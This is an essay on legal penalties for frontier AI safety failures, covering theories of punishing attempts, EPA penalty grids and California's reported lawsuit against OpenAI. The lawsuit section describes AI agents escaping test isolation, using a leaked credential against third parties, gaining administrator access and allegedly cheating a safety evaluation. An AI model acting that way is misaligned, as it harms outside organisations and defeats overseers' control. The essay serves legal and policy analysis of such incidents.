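Lewis considered the reply that success shows a more determined attempt. He agreed that courts should punish more dangerous attempts more severely, and could measure the danger by the risk to the victim. But he thought success was very unreliable evidence of determination. He compared relying on it to giving older offenders longer sentences because older people tend to try harder. In the example of the skipped test, the disaster justifies raising the estimated risk by about two thirds, but counting realised harm makes the penalty a hundred times larger.

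Some philosophers believe in moral luck, the idea that chance can make one person more blameworthy than another. Lewis replied that this mostly gives the problem a name. He accepts that someone who happens to face a temptation can end up worse than someone who never does, because the two then act differently, but Dee and Dum acted the same way.

Lewis then offered his own defense. He imagined courts sentencing everyone who attempted murder to a lottery in which the chance of execution matched the risk to the victim. All equally dangerous offenders would face the same odds, so in one sense they would receive equal punishment. Lewis argued that existing law is a disguised lottery of this kind, in which the sentence depends on whether the victim dies. He thought this defense was better than the other justifications, but probably not good enough.

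Pomona College's *Punishment lottery*, notes for a philosophy course, records a student's objection that the loser of the lottery still suffers more than an equally guilty winner. The notes answer that people who buy an ordinary lottery ticket and lose can't complain that the result is unfair. The same arguably applies to a company that skips a test to launch earlier, since it took the risk for its own benefit.

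Even if it is fair to penalise only the companies whose risks materialise, this approach works only if those companies can pay a penalty as large as the harm. In the example, a 1 percent chance of a $2 billion penalty matches the $20 million of expected harm, but a 1 percent chance of a $1 million penalty costs the company only $10,000 on average. If a state punishes only realised harm and caps penalties at a low amount, even the companies it penalises pay far less than the harm they caused.

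Another set of course notes, Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Fall 2019* (2019), raises a different objection to Lewis. Anyone who attempts a crime hopes to succeed, so a penalty for success alone should be enough to deter attempts. This argument works less well for developers, because a company that skips a safety test hopes there won't be a disaster, and if it is confident that there won't be, it can easily ignore a penalty for causing one.

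### Shavell's case for punishing attempts

The legal economist Steven Shavell argues in *Deterrence and the Punishment of Attempts* (1990) that the law deters people when the expected sanction (the sanction's size multiplied by the chance of receiving it) exceeds what they gain from the act. Punishing attempts that do no harm raises this chance, so the law can deter more people without increasing the maximum sanction.

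Penalising violations that cause no harm matters most when the penalty is capped. If the state discovers only one in ten harmless skipped tests and fines the company $1 million for each one it discovers, the expected penalty per skipped test is about $100,000, ten times what it would be if the company paid only after a disaster. This advantage disappears if the state almost never detects harmless violations, so the test records and audits in the Michigan and Illinois bills matter as much as the penalty clause.

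Shavell argued that a court that knows everything about an act can calculate the potential harm and impose the same sanction as if the harm had occurred. A court with less information should do the same, but it needs to find out how likely the attempt was to succeed. This is difficult but manageable for a gunshot, and harder for a language model that might help a terrorist, because experts disagree about the probability. Shavell's argument therefore supports including "could have" in a penalty clause, but a judge would still have to decide which expert to believe.

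### Weil's proposal to price catastrophes through smaller harms

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who specialises in climate law (Filan, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, interview, 2024), wants private lawsuits to help reduce catastrophic risk from AI. His *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) starts from the problem that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. The threat of liability is weakest for these catastrophes because a company can't pay for the deaths of millions of people, and after the worst disasters there may be no court to order it to.

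Weil proposes making developers pay for these risks earlier. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that a court can compensate, the victim could also receive punitive damages for the catastrophe that the developer risked. As a hypothetical example, suppose that releasing a model creates a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, so the expected harm is $100 million. Suppose also that one release in ten leads to a smaller case, such as a model escaping its operator's control and stealing $5 million. If punitive damages are $1 billion in each such case, the developer would pay an average of $100 million per release, which equals the expected harm of the catastrophe.

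In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of the proposal, Weil wrote that this would require changing US law so that victims no longer had to prove the developer was negligent, and so that courts could award punitive damages in more cases. He conceded that these recommendations are much more controversial than his description of existing law.

One problem is that developers might prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. For example, they could stop a model from stealing by blocking its access to banks, but the model would still be just as able to evade human control. The public would then lose the warnings that small accidents provide, while most of the danger remained. Weil acknowledged this in an online discussion and proposed giving heavy weight to how closely the two risks are linked. Punitive damages would be available only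 to the extent that the cheapest ways to prevent the smaller harm would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They would probably be available if a model evaded its operator and stole money, but not if it gave bad tax advice.

The US Constitution is another obstacle. In 2003, the Supreme Court wrote that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of the compensation would be acceptable. In the example above, the multiple is 200. Courts would also need to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, as they would under the Michigan and Illinois bills.

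Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued that tort law, the law of private injury suits, should mostly fill gaps until regulators have proper rules for frontier AI. Weil (2024) disagreed in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, arguing that liability addresses the central problem directly by making developers pay for the risks they impose on others. The disagreement depends partly on whether one expects smaller accidents before a catastrophe, because without them courts will have no earlier case in which to award punitive damages.

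In the example of the skipped test, a court could award Weil's punitive damages against the company only if someone suffered a harm that the court could compensate. If nothing happened, there would be no plaintiff, and there probably wouldn't be one in the near miss either. The Michigan and Illinois bills would let the attorney general seek a penalty in both cases, but only up to $1 million. According to Harvard College's (2026) announcement of a talk, Weil's broader plan also requires developers to carry more liability insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities increase. Insurers could then charge for the risk before anyone was hurt.

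The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026, would protect developers from liability for critical harms they had not caused intentionally or recklessly, provided they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A company that skipped a test through mere carelessness might owe nothing to the victims of a disaster, even though victims of a smaller accident could still sue.

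## How environmental law scores severity and potential harm

By early December 2026, no court appeared to have set a penalty under a frontier AI law, so there is no precedent for converting severity into dollars. Environmental regulators have done this for decades. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a written method for setting penalties under the federal hazardous waste law, the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA). The agency's enforcement chief sent the policy to its regional offices in June 2003 (Suarez, 2003), and EPA still lists it online (*Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA) Civil Penalty Policy*, 2003). The New Mexico Environment Department (NMED) describes its *HWA Civil Penalty Policy* (2017) as consistent with EPA's.

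RCRA itself gives the agency little guidance. It tells EPA to consider the seriousness of the violation and any good-faith efforts to comply. EPA worked out the rest and arrived at this formula:

Penalty = grid amount + amount for further days ± adjustments + economic benefit

EPA staff use the policy to set the penalty they seek in the agency's own proceedings and the minimum they will accept in a settlement. In federal court, the government can ask for any amount the facts justify, up to the statutory maximum. Its lawyers may tell a judge that their figure fits the policy, but EPA instructs them not to suggest that the judge has to follow the policy.

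### The grid

Officials grade each violation as major, moderate or minor for its potential for harm and again for its extent of deviation, meaning how far the company departed from the rule. Together, the two grades give a dollar range. The table shows each range as a percentage of the top figure, $27,500.

| Potential for harm | Major deviation | Moderate deviation | Minor deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
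| Major | $22,000–27,500 (80–100%) | $16,500–21,999 (60–80%) | $12,100–16,499 (44–60%) |
| Moderate | $8,800–12,099 (32–44%) | $5,500–8,799 (20–32%) | $3,300–5,499 (12–20%) |
| Minor | $1,650–3,299 (6–12%) | $550–1,649 (2–6%) | $110–549 (0.4–2%) |

For example, a hazardous waste site must inspect its containers every week. If it inspects them only twice a month, the potential for harm is moderate, since a container could leak for up to two weeks before anyone noticed. The potential for harm could be minor if someone typed a name on a shipping form that requires a handwritten signature. On the scale for deviation from the requirement, having no plan for closing the site is major, while leaving one small step out of the plan is minor.

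The grid puts more weight on potential harm than on actual harm. Suarez explained that violators "rarely have any control over whether their pollution actually causes harm", which is close to Lewis's argument about luck. A company that contaminates water therefore doesn't get a lower grade if nobody happens to drink it. Actual harm can still increase the penalty. If a violation has done significant harm and the danger continues, the agency may demand the statutory maximum for every day.

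Potential for harm also includes damage to the regulatory system. Owners of waste sites must set aside money for closing them, in some cases through a trust with prescribed wording. An owner who changes the wording so that the money might not be available has committed a violation with major potential for harm, even though the violation is only in the wording of a document.

California grades hazardous waste violations on the same two scales, under *Determining the Initial Penalty for Each Violation* in the California Code of Regulations. This could help an attorney general persuade a California judge that "severity" in SB 53 includes potential harm. A developer would reply that the waste regulation expressly mentions potential harm and SB 53 doesn't.

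The dollar amounts in the grid date from 2003, when EPA could seek at most $27,500 per day for each violation. The maximum has been $93,058 since 8 January 2025, according to *New Maximum Civil Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2025) by the training company Lion Technology. RCRA has several penalty provisions, and JD Supra's *New Year, New Penalties* lists daily maximums from $74,943 to $124,426. These figures normally rise every January, but they didn't in 2026 because a government shutdown had stopped the Bureau of Labor Statistics from producing the price data that the adjustment requires. Vought told agencies to keep using the 2025 levels in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* (2026).

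EPA (2025) noted when it raised the maximums that it still calculates each penalty from the facts of the case and its penalty policies, so a higher maximum doesn't automatically change the amount it seeks. EPA adjusts those policies for inflation separately. Its *Enforcement Policy, Guidance & Publications* lists the 2024 adjustments as the ones in effect, so the current grid amounts are higher than those in the table.

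### Further days, adjustments and the violator's gain

The grid covers only the first day of a violation. For each further day, officials add roughly 5 to 20 percent of the grid amount. Except in highly unusual cases, they must add this for days 2 to 180 if the potential for harm is major and the deviation is major or moderate. For the lowest grades and for any days after day 180, they can choose whether to add it.

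Officials can then raise or lower the sum of these amounts, normally by up to 25 percent for each factor and by up to 40 percent in unusual cases. They can raise it if the company acted deliberately or carelessly, or has broken environmental laws before. An earlier violation counts if a regulator responded to it in any way, even with an informal warning letter. A definition like this would have settled most of the dispute over what makes a violation "subsequent" in New York and Illinois.

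A company can get a reduction if it reports and corrects a violation before EPA discovers it, unless the law already required the report. It gets no reduction for merely starting to comply or for not knowing the law. EPA also considers whether a company can afford the penalty, but the company has to prove that it can't. EPA may still seek an amount that would put a company out of business, for example if it refuses to correct a serious violation.

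Finally, EPA adds the economic benefit, which is the money the company gained by breaking the law. Sometimes the company only delayed an expense, such as installing monitoring equipment, so its gain is what it could earn on the money in the meantime. If it skipped a yearly test that it will never have to make up, it saved the full cost of the test. It may also have made profits that it could not have made legally, which EPA calls an illegal competitive advantage. EPA officials normally won't settle for less than the economic benefit, because a company that still profits from a violation after paying the penalty has little reason to comply.

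The policy also has rules for counting violations, which SB 53 lacks. Violations get separate penalties if they result from independent acts and each requires proof of something the others don't. A company that misses four quarterly groundwater samples has committed four violations. If it misses daily inspections for a month, officials can treat this as one violation and add to the penalty for each further day. By this standard, the five untested models in the earlier SB 53 example would probably count as five violations.

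One violation can automatically lead to others. A company that never installed monitoring wells can't take samples from them or keep records of the results, and EPA may seek one penalty for all of these violations if the total is high enough to deter. Similarly, a developer that skipped a test might owe only one penalty for the missing test and the missing results. A second penalty would be harder to avoid if the developer publicly claimed to have run the test, because the state would also have to prove a false statement.

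### A worked example: the skipped test

No state has adopted EPA's grid for frontier AI, so the following calculation is only an illustration. It uses the earlier example of a developer that skipped a promised pathogen test on a dangerous model, in the version where nobody misuses the model. Suppose also that a manager skipped the test knowingly, another team found out and told the attorney general, and the company ran the test and fixed the safeguards at the end of day 120.

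The potential for harm is major because the violation may pose a substantial risk to people. The deviation is major because the company didn't run the test at all. The company had also received a warning letter about an earlier broken promise. The table uses the midpoint of each range in the 2003 policy and rounds to the nearest dollar.

| Step | Calculation | Change | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
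| First day | Midpoint of $22,000–27,500 | +$24,750 | $24,750 |
| Days 2 to 120 | 119 days × $3,300, the midpoint of $1,100–5,500 | +$392,700 | $417,450 |
| Deliberate violation | 25% of $417,450 | +$104,363 | $521,813 |
| Earlier violation | 10% of $417,450 | +$41,745 | $563,558 |
| Voluntary report | 10% of $417,450 | −$41,745 | $521,813 |
| Delayed cost of the test | 8% yearly return on $300,000 for four months | +$8,000 | $529,813 |
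| Profit from launching three weeks early | Assumed | +$2,000,000 | $2,529,813 |
| SB 53's cap for one violation | | −$1,529,813 | $1,000,000 |

The total stays below SB 53's $1 million cap until the profit from the early launch is added. That profit raises the total to about $2.5 million, and the cap reduces it by about $1.5 million. The company gained $2,008,000 from the violation, so it is still $1,008,000 ahead after paying the maximum penalty. EPA's maximum would not have reduced the total, because it grows with each day of violation and would be $3.3 million after 120 days at the 2003 rate. The full amount would also be below New York's $3 million cap for a subsequent violation.

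This calculation probably understates how much a judge would award under SB 53 for the danger itself. EPA's amounts are small because they apply per day, unlike SB 53's cap. A judge could instead apply the grid's percentages to the cap. A violation with two major grades would then cost 80 to 100 percent of the cap, or $900,000 at the midpoint. The same net increase of 25 percent would bring this to $1,125,000, which is $125,000 over the cap even before the judge considered the company's profit. The judge would have little room to punish a deliberate violation more than a careless one, unless they started well below the cap.

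EPA also counts the company's gain from the violation, but under SB 53 judges must set the amount by the severity of the violation, and a late report isn't more severe because it saved money. The attorney general could point out that EPA added economic benefit even though RCRA's provision on agency penalties doesn't mention it either. But EPA administers RCRA, while no California agency has authority to define severity under SB 53. The profit in this example might still count as evidence that the company had a motive to skip the test and therefore did so deliberately.

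### Starting from the maximum or from the gain

Judges set penalties under the Clean Water Act by weighing a list of factors rather than using a grid. They must consider the seriousness of the violations, the violator's economic benefit from them, its history of such violations, its good-faith efforts to comply, the effect of the penalty on its finances and "such other matters as justice may require". Congress didn't specify a starting point for the calculation, so courts have developed two methods.

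The top-down method starts at the statutory maximum penalty. In *Atlantic States Legal Foundation, Inc. v. Tyson Foods, Inc*, a pollution suit against a poultry company, Judge Kravitch (1990) of the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, directed the trial court to determine the maximum first. If the trial court then imposed less, it had to base the reduction on the statutory factors and explain how much weight it gave each. Under the same decision, a company that starts complying after a suit begins can escape an injunction if the violation isn't reasonably likely to recur, but it can still owe the penalty, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Atlantic States Legal Found. v. Tyson Foods, Inc* (1990).

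The bottom-up method starts from what the company gained. In *United States v. Smithfield Foods* (1999), the trial judge had estimated that Smithfield, a pork producer, saved about $4.2 million by polluting a Virginia river, and had imposed a penalty of three times that amount, $12.6 million. Another appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, largely upheld the decision, accepting the method as a proper use of the judge's discretion but not requiring other judges to follow it. Smithfield asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. The first question listed in *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, by Waxman, Schiffer and colleagues, was whether the federal government could sue at all over a permit that combined federal and state limits. The Court declined to hear the case.

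In the skipped-test example, the choice between the methods makes no difference as long as the judge counts the profit from the early launch. A top-down judge starts at the $1 million cap, while a bottom-up judge starts at $2,008,000 and would have to award $1 million unless other factors reduced the amount by more than half.

Now suppose the company would have launched on the same day anyway, so its only gain was the $8,000 from paying for the test late. A bottom-up judge who tripled the gain, as in *Smithfield*, would impose $24,000. A top-down judge who halved the maximum because the company reported itself would impose $500,000, about 21 times as much. The bottom-up method works well for a factory that saved millions on treatment equipment, but badly when a cheap precaution would have prevented a great danger, as will often be true of a safety test or an incident report.

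The top-down method also fits the frontier AI laws better, because each sets a maximum penalty and directs the judge to consider severity. A judge who had to justify every reduction would also leave a clearer record for appeal. The method's weakness is that the parties may dispute the maximum. In *Chesapeake Bay Foundation v. Gwaltney of Smithfield* (Merhige, 1985), the company no longer contested that it had polluted Virginia's waters, but the two sides still disagreed about both the maximum, which the plaintiffs put at $8.3 million, and the right amount. Under SB 53, the parties could similarly disagree over whether five untested models mean a starting point of $1 million or $5 million.

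Courts have imposed penalties near SB 53's cap on businesses much smaller than the developers it covers. In the 1980s, a Maryland paper mill had to pay $977,000 for violating its permit to discharge wastewater, according to a Department of Justice brief to the Supreme Court, and an appeals court upheld the amount.

### What doesn't carry over to AI

An EPA official grades potential harm by looking at the amount and toxicity of the waste, how it could spread through air or groundwater, and how many people live nearby. An inspector can count the drums of waste, check them for rust, and send samples to a laboratory. Regulators can also compare a new case with decades of records of leaks and spills.

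Some of these questions have counterparts in AI. The state could find out how many people had access to a model, how long it was available and whether its safeguards worked. A test might show that the model gives better instructions for making a pathogen than a textbook does. But there are no past AI catastrophes to use for comparison, and there is no standard way to convert a test score into a probability of harm.

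EPA's three grades don't require an exact probability, which helps when estimates differ by a factor of two or three. But estimates of AI risk can differ enough to span all three grades. The attorney general's expert might call the risk from the skipped test substantial, while the developer's expert calls it relatively low. The table shows how much this disagreement matters. It leaves out the company's economic benefit and keeps everything else the same.

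| Potential for harm | First day | Days 2 to 120 | Total after the 25% increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | $24,750 | $392,700 | $521,813 |
| Moderate | $10,450 | $170,170 | $225,774 |
| Minor | $2,475 | $45,815 | $60,362 |

The penalty is almost nine times as high for the major grade as for the minor one. The additions for further days are optional in the minor case, and without them the total would be about $3,100. Even if everyone agreed that the potential for harm was major, the total could be from $191,125 to $852,500, depending on which amounts the official picked within the ranges. The grid makes a judge's reasoning easier to follow and challenge, but it can't settle the disagreement about the risk.

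The deviation scale is easier to apply to AI, since a court can compare what a company promised with what it did. But the government writes hazardous waste rules, while each AI developer writes its own framework, so a low grade for deviation may only mean that the company promised little.

EPA's category of harm to the regulatory system may be the most useful category for the frontier AI laws, because those laws mostly punish failures of disclosure. If a developer hides for months that a model has been deceiving it, the state loses the chance to investigate or warn others. A judge could treat that as serious without estimating the odds of a catastrophe. A complete report that arrives one day late and delays nothing would be a minor violation, closer to the typed signature on the shipping form.

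## California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the intrusion into Hugging Face and other incidents in which the company lost control of its AI agents. It was the first state lawsuit over these attacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Bonta sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, the statute at issue in the Nationwide case, and also claimed that OpenAI's testing was a public nuisance. Governments have long brought nuisance claims against polluters and people who block roads. He did not seek the penalty in SB 53, although California passed that law for companies like OpenAI. No court has ruled on either claim.

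### The July intrusion and the other incidents

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of an OpenAI test of how well experimental models could hack, and it lasted about two and a half days. About 700 agents carried out 17,600 actions, and Hugging Face's security team worked full-time on the response for two weeks, according to Clubic's *OpenAI aurait perdu le contrôle de ses agents IA*, a French account of the complaint.

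The agents accessed five customer datasets at Hugging Face, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI has said the incident did not affect customer data, but it may have meant only its own customers' data.

OpenAI accepts the basic account of events, much of which comes from its own report of 26 August. California and OpenAI disagree about what the company should have foreseen and whether it misled the public.

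| | What OpenAI has acknowledged | What the state alleges |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Experimental models got around controls that should have isolated them from the internet | OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a "flawed and exploitable" environment |
| Warnings | OpenAI learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face | OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs that agents had escaped |
| Public statements | OpenAI needed stronger safeguards and more transparency | OpenAI's promises of strict control and constant oversight were misleading |

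Bonta argues that the attack was foreseeable, partly because of events that preceded it. He alleges that OpenAI found one of its agents on the internet on 26 May, that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that a service the agents were misusing broke down on 4 July. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, allegedly without closer monitoring. If this is right, the company had its first warning six weeks before the restart. Each event may have looked less alarming before the attack, and a court would need internal messages to find out who knew what.

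The complaint also covers the Wikimedia Foundation, Australian government websites and RubyGems, a repository of software packages. In another incident, agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems, including the one that stores its passwords and keys. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* that OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems. The state says some agents reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses.

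Bonta told the press that the Hugging Face attack was "only one of 80 known incidents". According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, these are cases in which OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents during testing. They aren't 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks, and some may have harmed nobody. The state alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the 80.

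### From a joint letter to a subpoena

On 4 August, a group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the breach, which they described as an attempt to cheat on a safety evaluation (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). They also called on the company to stop the tests that had led to the breach until it could show it could run them safely, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. An injunction could require much the same thing, but OpenAI could legally refuse the letter's request.

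Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on 30 September. Clubic reports that OpenAI replied with a 14-page letter and no documents, and later sent some already public material and some redacted correspondence. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "thwarted" his investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, says the company has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and will continue to do so.

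The attorney general had no SB 53 incident report because state officials had concluded that the intrusion was below the law's reporting threshold. A lawsuit gives him better ways to get information, since each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, and the judge can penalise a party that refuses. He could have asked a court to enforce his subpoena instead, but that would have produced only information. This may be one reason he sued less than seven weeks after serving the subpoena.

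### What the older laws offer

The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which allows public officials to abate a public nuisance. The caption doesn't cite SB 53. The table compares what the state could obtain under each law.

| | SB 53 | Unfair Competition Law | Public nuisance |
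|---|---|---|---|
| What the state must prove | One of four specific failures | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice | A substantial and unreasonable interference with a public right |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $2,500 per violation | None |
| Injunction | No | Yes | Yes, to abate the nuisance |
| Other money | No | Restitution and surrender of profits | The cost of abatement |

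Some news reports mix up the claims. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* describes the nuisance as a violation of the law against unfair business practices, but Bonta pleads nuisance and unfair business practices separately. Legal Reader's *California Files New Lawsuit Against OpenAI After Hugging Face Hack* mentions a request for "monetary damages", which the complaint's title doesn't list. Hugging Face would have to sue separately to recover the cost of its two weeks of work, unless the court treated some of that cost as restitution.

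An injunction is probably the most important remedy in the case. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, Bonta's suit would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. SB 53 only holds a developer to the framework it wrote, whereas a judge could order safeguards that OpenAI never promised. If the company deliberately disobeyed an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law, it would risk contempt and a further civil penalty of up to $6,000 per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counting separately.

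Bonta also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the attorney general can claim such profits, but private plaintiffs can't unless the money came from them. This remedy covers the violator's gain, which EPA adds to its penalties but which is hard to count as part of a violation's severity under SB 53. The amount would be difficult to work out because the state would have to show what OpenAI earned by testing models unsafely, for example by releasing one sooner than it otherwise could have. At least one of the models in the July attack was unreleased at the time, so it hadn't yet earned anything from customers.

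The claim about misleading statements is easier to prove under the Unfair Competition Law than under SB 53. A practice is "fraudulent" under the Unfair Competition Law if it is likely to deceive the public. The state doesn't have to prove that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone or that any particular user relied on its statements. SB 53's rule covers fewer kinds of statements and excuses honest, reasonable mistakes.

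OpenAI could reply that phrases such as "robust monitoring" are too vague to be false, but a promise of constant oversight is easier to check. Bonta alleges that the company monitored in real time the written reasoning of models its employees used, but didn't do so for agents in training. If OpenAI's promises covered those agents, this would be strong evidence that the promises were misleading.

The company might also argue that statements about research safety are part of a public debate, so the First Amendment protects them more than advertising. Nike made a similar argument when a Californian sued it, accusing it of lying about conditions in the factories that made its shoes. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court held that the state's consumer laws could apply because Nike had made factual claims about its own operations to protect its sales. OpenAI's assurances to its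 users look similar to Nike's claims.

### Borrowing SB 53's duties

SB 53 could matter in the case even though Bonta didn't bring a separate claim under it. A business practice is "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law if another law forbids it. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court let customers base such a claim on a federal banking law, although Congress had removed their right to sue under that law directly.

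Bonta could argue that OpenAI violated SB 53 by not following its published framework, and ask for an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law. The injunction would order OpenAI to follow the framework, a remedy SB 53 doesn't provide on its own. The Unfair Competition Law's remedies are available in addition to those in other laws unless a statute expressly rules this out, and SB 53 preserves them.

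OpenAI could answer that legislators included injunctions in SB 1047 but left them out of SB 53, so a court shouldn't add them back through another statute. That argument seems weak, because leaving out a remedy doesn't expressly forbid it. A stronger reply would be that the company didn't violate SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", but SB 53 makes this a violation only if those policies were part of the published framework. If they weren't, the policies could still be evidence that the company's public assurances were misleading.

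He could also borrow from other laws. IBTimes UK reports that the claim covers agents' unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and section 502 of California's Penal Code makes it a crime to access a computer knowingly and without permission. Proving that OpenAI acted "knowingly" would be difficult. During the attack, one agent noted that it was using a leaked credential against a third party, possibly outside the limits of its task. But an AI agent isn't a legal person, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have known about the attack while it was happening. The state would have to persuade a judge that ignoring the earlier warnings was enough, or that the company is responsible for what its agents "knew". A breach of a framework is easier to prove because SB 53 doesn't require knowledge.

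OpenAI might also argue that it did nothing wrong because SB 53 didn't require a report. In *Cel-Tech Communications v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the California Supreme Court held that plaintiffs can't use the Unfair Competition Law against conduct that the legislature has permitted. But the court also held that the legislature doesn't permit an activity just by failing to forbid it. SB 53 doesn't require companies to report every attack by their agents, but that doesn't mean it permits companies to let their agents attack others.

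If documents from the lawsuit show that OpenAI broke its framework, Bonta could ask to amend the complaint and add a claim for up to $1 million per violation.

### How many violations?

Bonta asks for $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, the most that section 17206 of the Business and Professions Code allows. The complaint names two defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, and lists 100 unnamed "Does", placeholders that let the state add other parties later. If the court holds both named defendants responsible for the same violation, the maximum penalty for that violation is $5,000.

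The total therefore depends mainly on how the court counts violations, and the statute doesn't define a violation. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), a case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, the California Supreme Court counted the people the sellers had misled rather than the false claims in each sales pitch. Violations are harder to count for newspaper advertisements because nobody knows exactly who read them. In *People v. Superior Court (Olson)* (1979), an appeals court treated each publication as at least one violation, with another for each person who read or responded to it.

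These penalties can add up to hundreds of millions of dollars, as they did in *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022). California sued the company over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, a surgical implant. After a trial without a jury, the judge counted 275,195 violations, largely by calculating how often the company had circulated misleading messages to doctors and patients. The judge imposed $1,250 per violation, half the maximum, for a total of about $344 million. The appeals court removed the penalties for 33,565 sales conversations because the state hadn't proved what the salespeople said in them, which reduced the total to about $302 million.

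The table applies different ways of counting to OpenAI. The last two rows use assumed numbers because it isn't known how long each statement stayed online or how many Californians read it.

| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum, one defendant | Maximum, both defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hugging Face attack as a whole | 1 | $2,500 | $5,000 |
| Each admitted loss of control | 80 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
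| Each agent in the attack | 700 | $1.75 million | $3.5 million |
| Each action in the attack | 17,600 | $44 million | $88 million |
| Each day that a misleading statement was online | 365 | $912,500 | $1.825 million |
| Each Californian who read a misleading statement | 1 million | $2.5 billion | $5 billion |

If each loss of control counts as one violation of the older law, the penalty is at most $400,000, less than the $1 million cap for a single SB 53 violation. With one defendant, reaching $1 million under the older law takes 400 violations.

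It makes more sense to count violations by test or incident than by agent or action, because OpenAI's alleged misconduct was running tests without adequate safeguards. Counting the 700 agents or their 17,600 actions would raise the total penalty, but the case for it is weak because the agents aren't separate companies and OpenAI didn't decide on each action. Counting actions would also make the penalty depend on how many steps an agent takes, so OpenAI would pay less for an agent that stole a database in 10 steps than for one that took 1,000 steps and stole nothing.

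The cases on deceptive marketing support counting the people who read a misleading statement, but Bonta would still need to prove how many did. Johnson & Johnson lost its appeal on written materials but won on conversations because nobody could prove what was said. OpenAI's web statistics might show how many Californians opened a safety page, but not whether they read the relevant sentence. The company could also argue that a technical document for researchers shouldn't count in the same way as a brochure for patients.

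A judge who found these totals absurd could base the penalty on the number of days instead. The trial judge did this in *People v. Overstock.com* (2017), a case about misleading price comparisons in an online shop, and imposed $6.8 million, which an appeals court upheld. For OpenAI, this method would produce a total close to the penalty for one or two violations of SB 53.

Once the judge has a count, section 17206 gives far more guidance on the amount than SB 53's single word "severity". Its factors fit the allegations against OpenAI fairly closely:

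- **Seriousness.** The agents broke into other organisations' systems, and Bonta argues that similar attacks could reach power grids, hospitals and banks.
- **Number and persistence.** OpenAI reported more than 80 losses of control, and another agent escaped its test environment on 20 September, after the company had promised improvements.
- **Duration.** The alleged warnings began at least six weeks before the tests restarted on 7 July.
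- **Willfulness.** Bonta alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" warnings. Ignoring a warning is much worse than missing it, so the evidence on this point could change the penalty considerably.
- **Wealth.** This factor lets the court set an amount that matters to a very large company.

The list isn't exhaustive. OpenAI could ask for a lower penalty because it published reports on the attack, and Bonta could ask for a higher one because the company allegedly obstructed his investigation.

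Under the *Nationwide* decision, a judge rather than a jury would decide whether OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law and how much it should pay. The maximum penalty depends heavily on how violations are counted, so the judge's discretion to set a reasonable sum below it matters a great deal. With 1 million readers and two defendants, a judge who thought $300 million was appropriate could set $150 per violation. The federal and state constitutions also forbid excessive fines. Johnson & Johnson raised this objection and lost, partly because the penalty was less than 1 percent of its net worth.

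### Is unsafe testing a public nuisance?

Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers the public and has disrupted local organisations and services. Under California law, a nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people, even if it affects some more than others. The interference must also be substantial and unreasonable, so a court weighs the harm against the social value of the conduct.

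The most useful precedent is *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017), in which ten California cities and counties sued companies that had sold lead paint. An appeals court agreed that three of them had helped create a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for use inside homes although they knew it was dangerous. The trial judge had ordered them to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for finding and removing the paint. The appeals court limited the fund to homes built before 1951, since the state hadn't proved that the companies promoted lead paint for use inside homes after 1950. The companies settled for $305 million.

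Bonta's case is stronger than the lead paint case on causation. The paint companies argued that their advertising was too remote from the harm, because other people had put the paint on their walls decades earlier. OpenAI ran the agents itself, on models it had built, and the attack on Hugging Face came directly from its tests. Bonta can also more easily show that OpenAI knew of the general danger, because the company had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for years. He alleges, but has not yet proved, that OpenAI knew this testing environment was unsafe.

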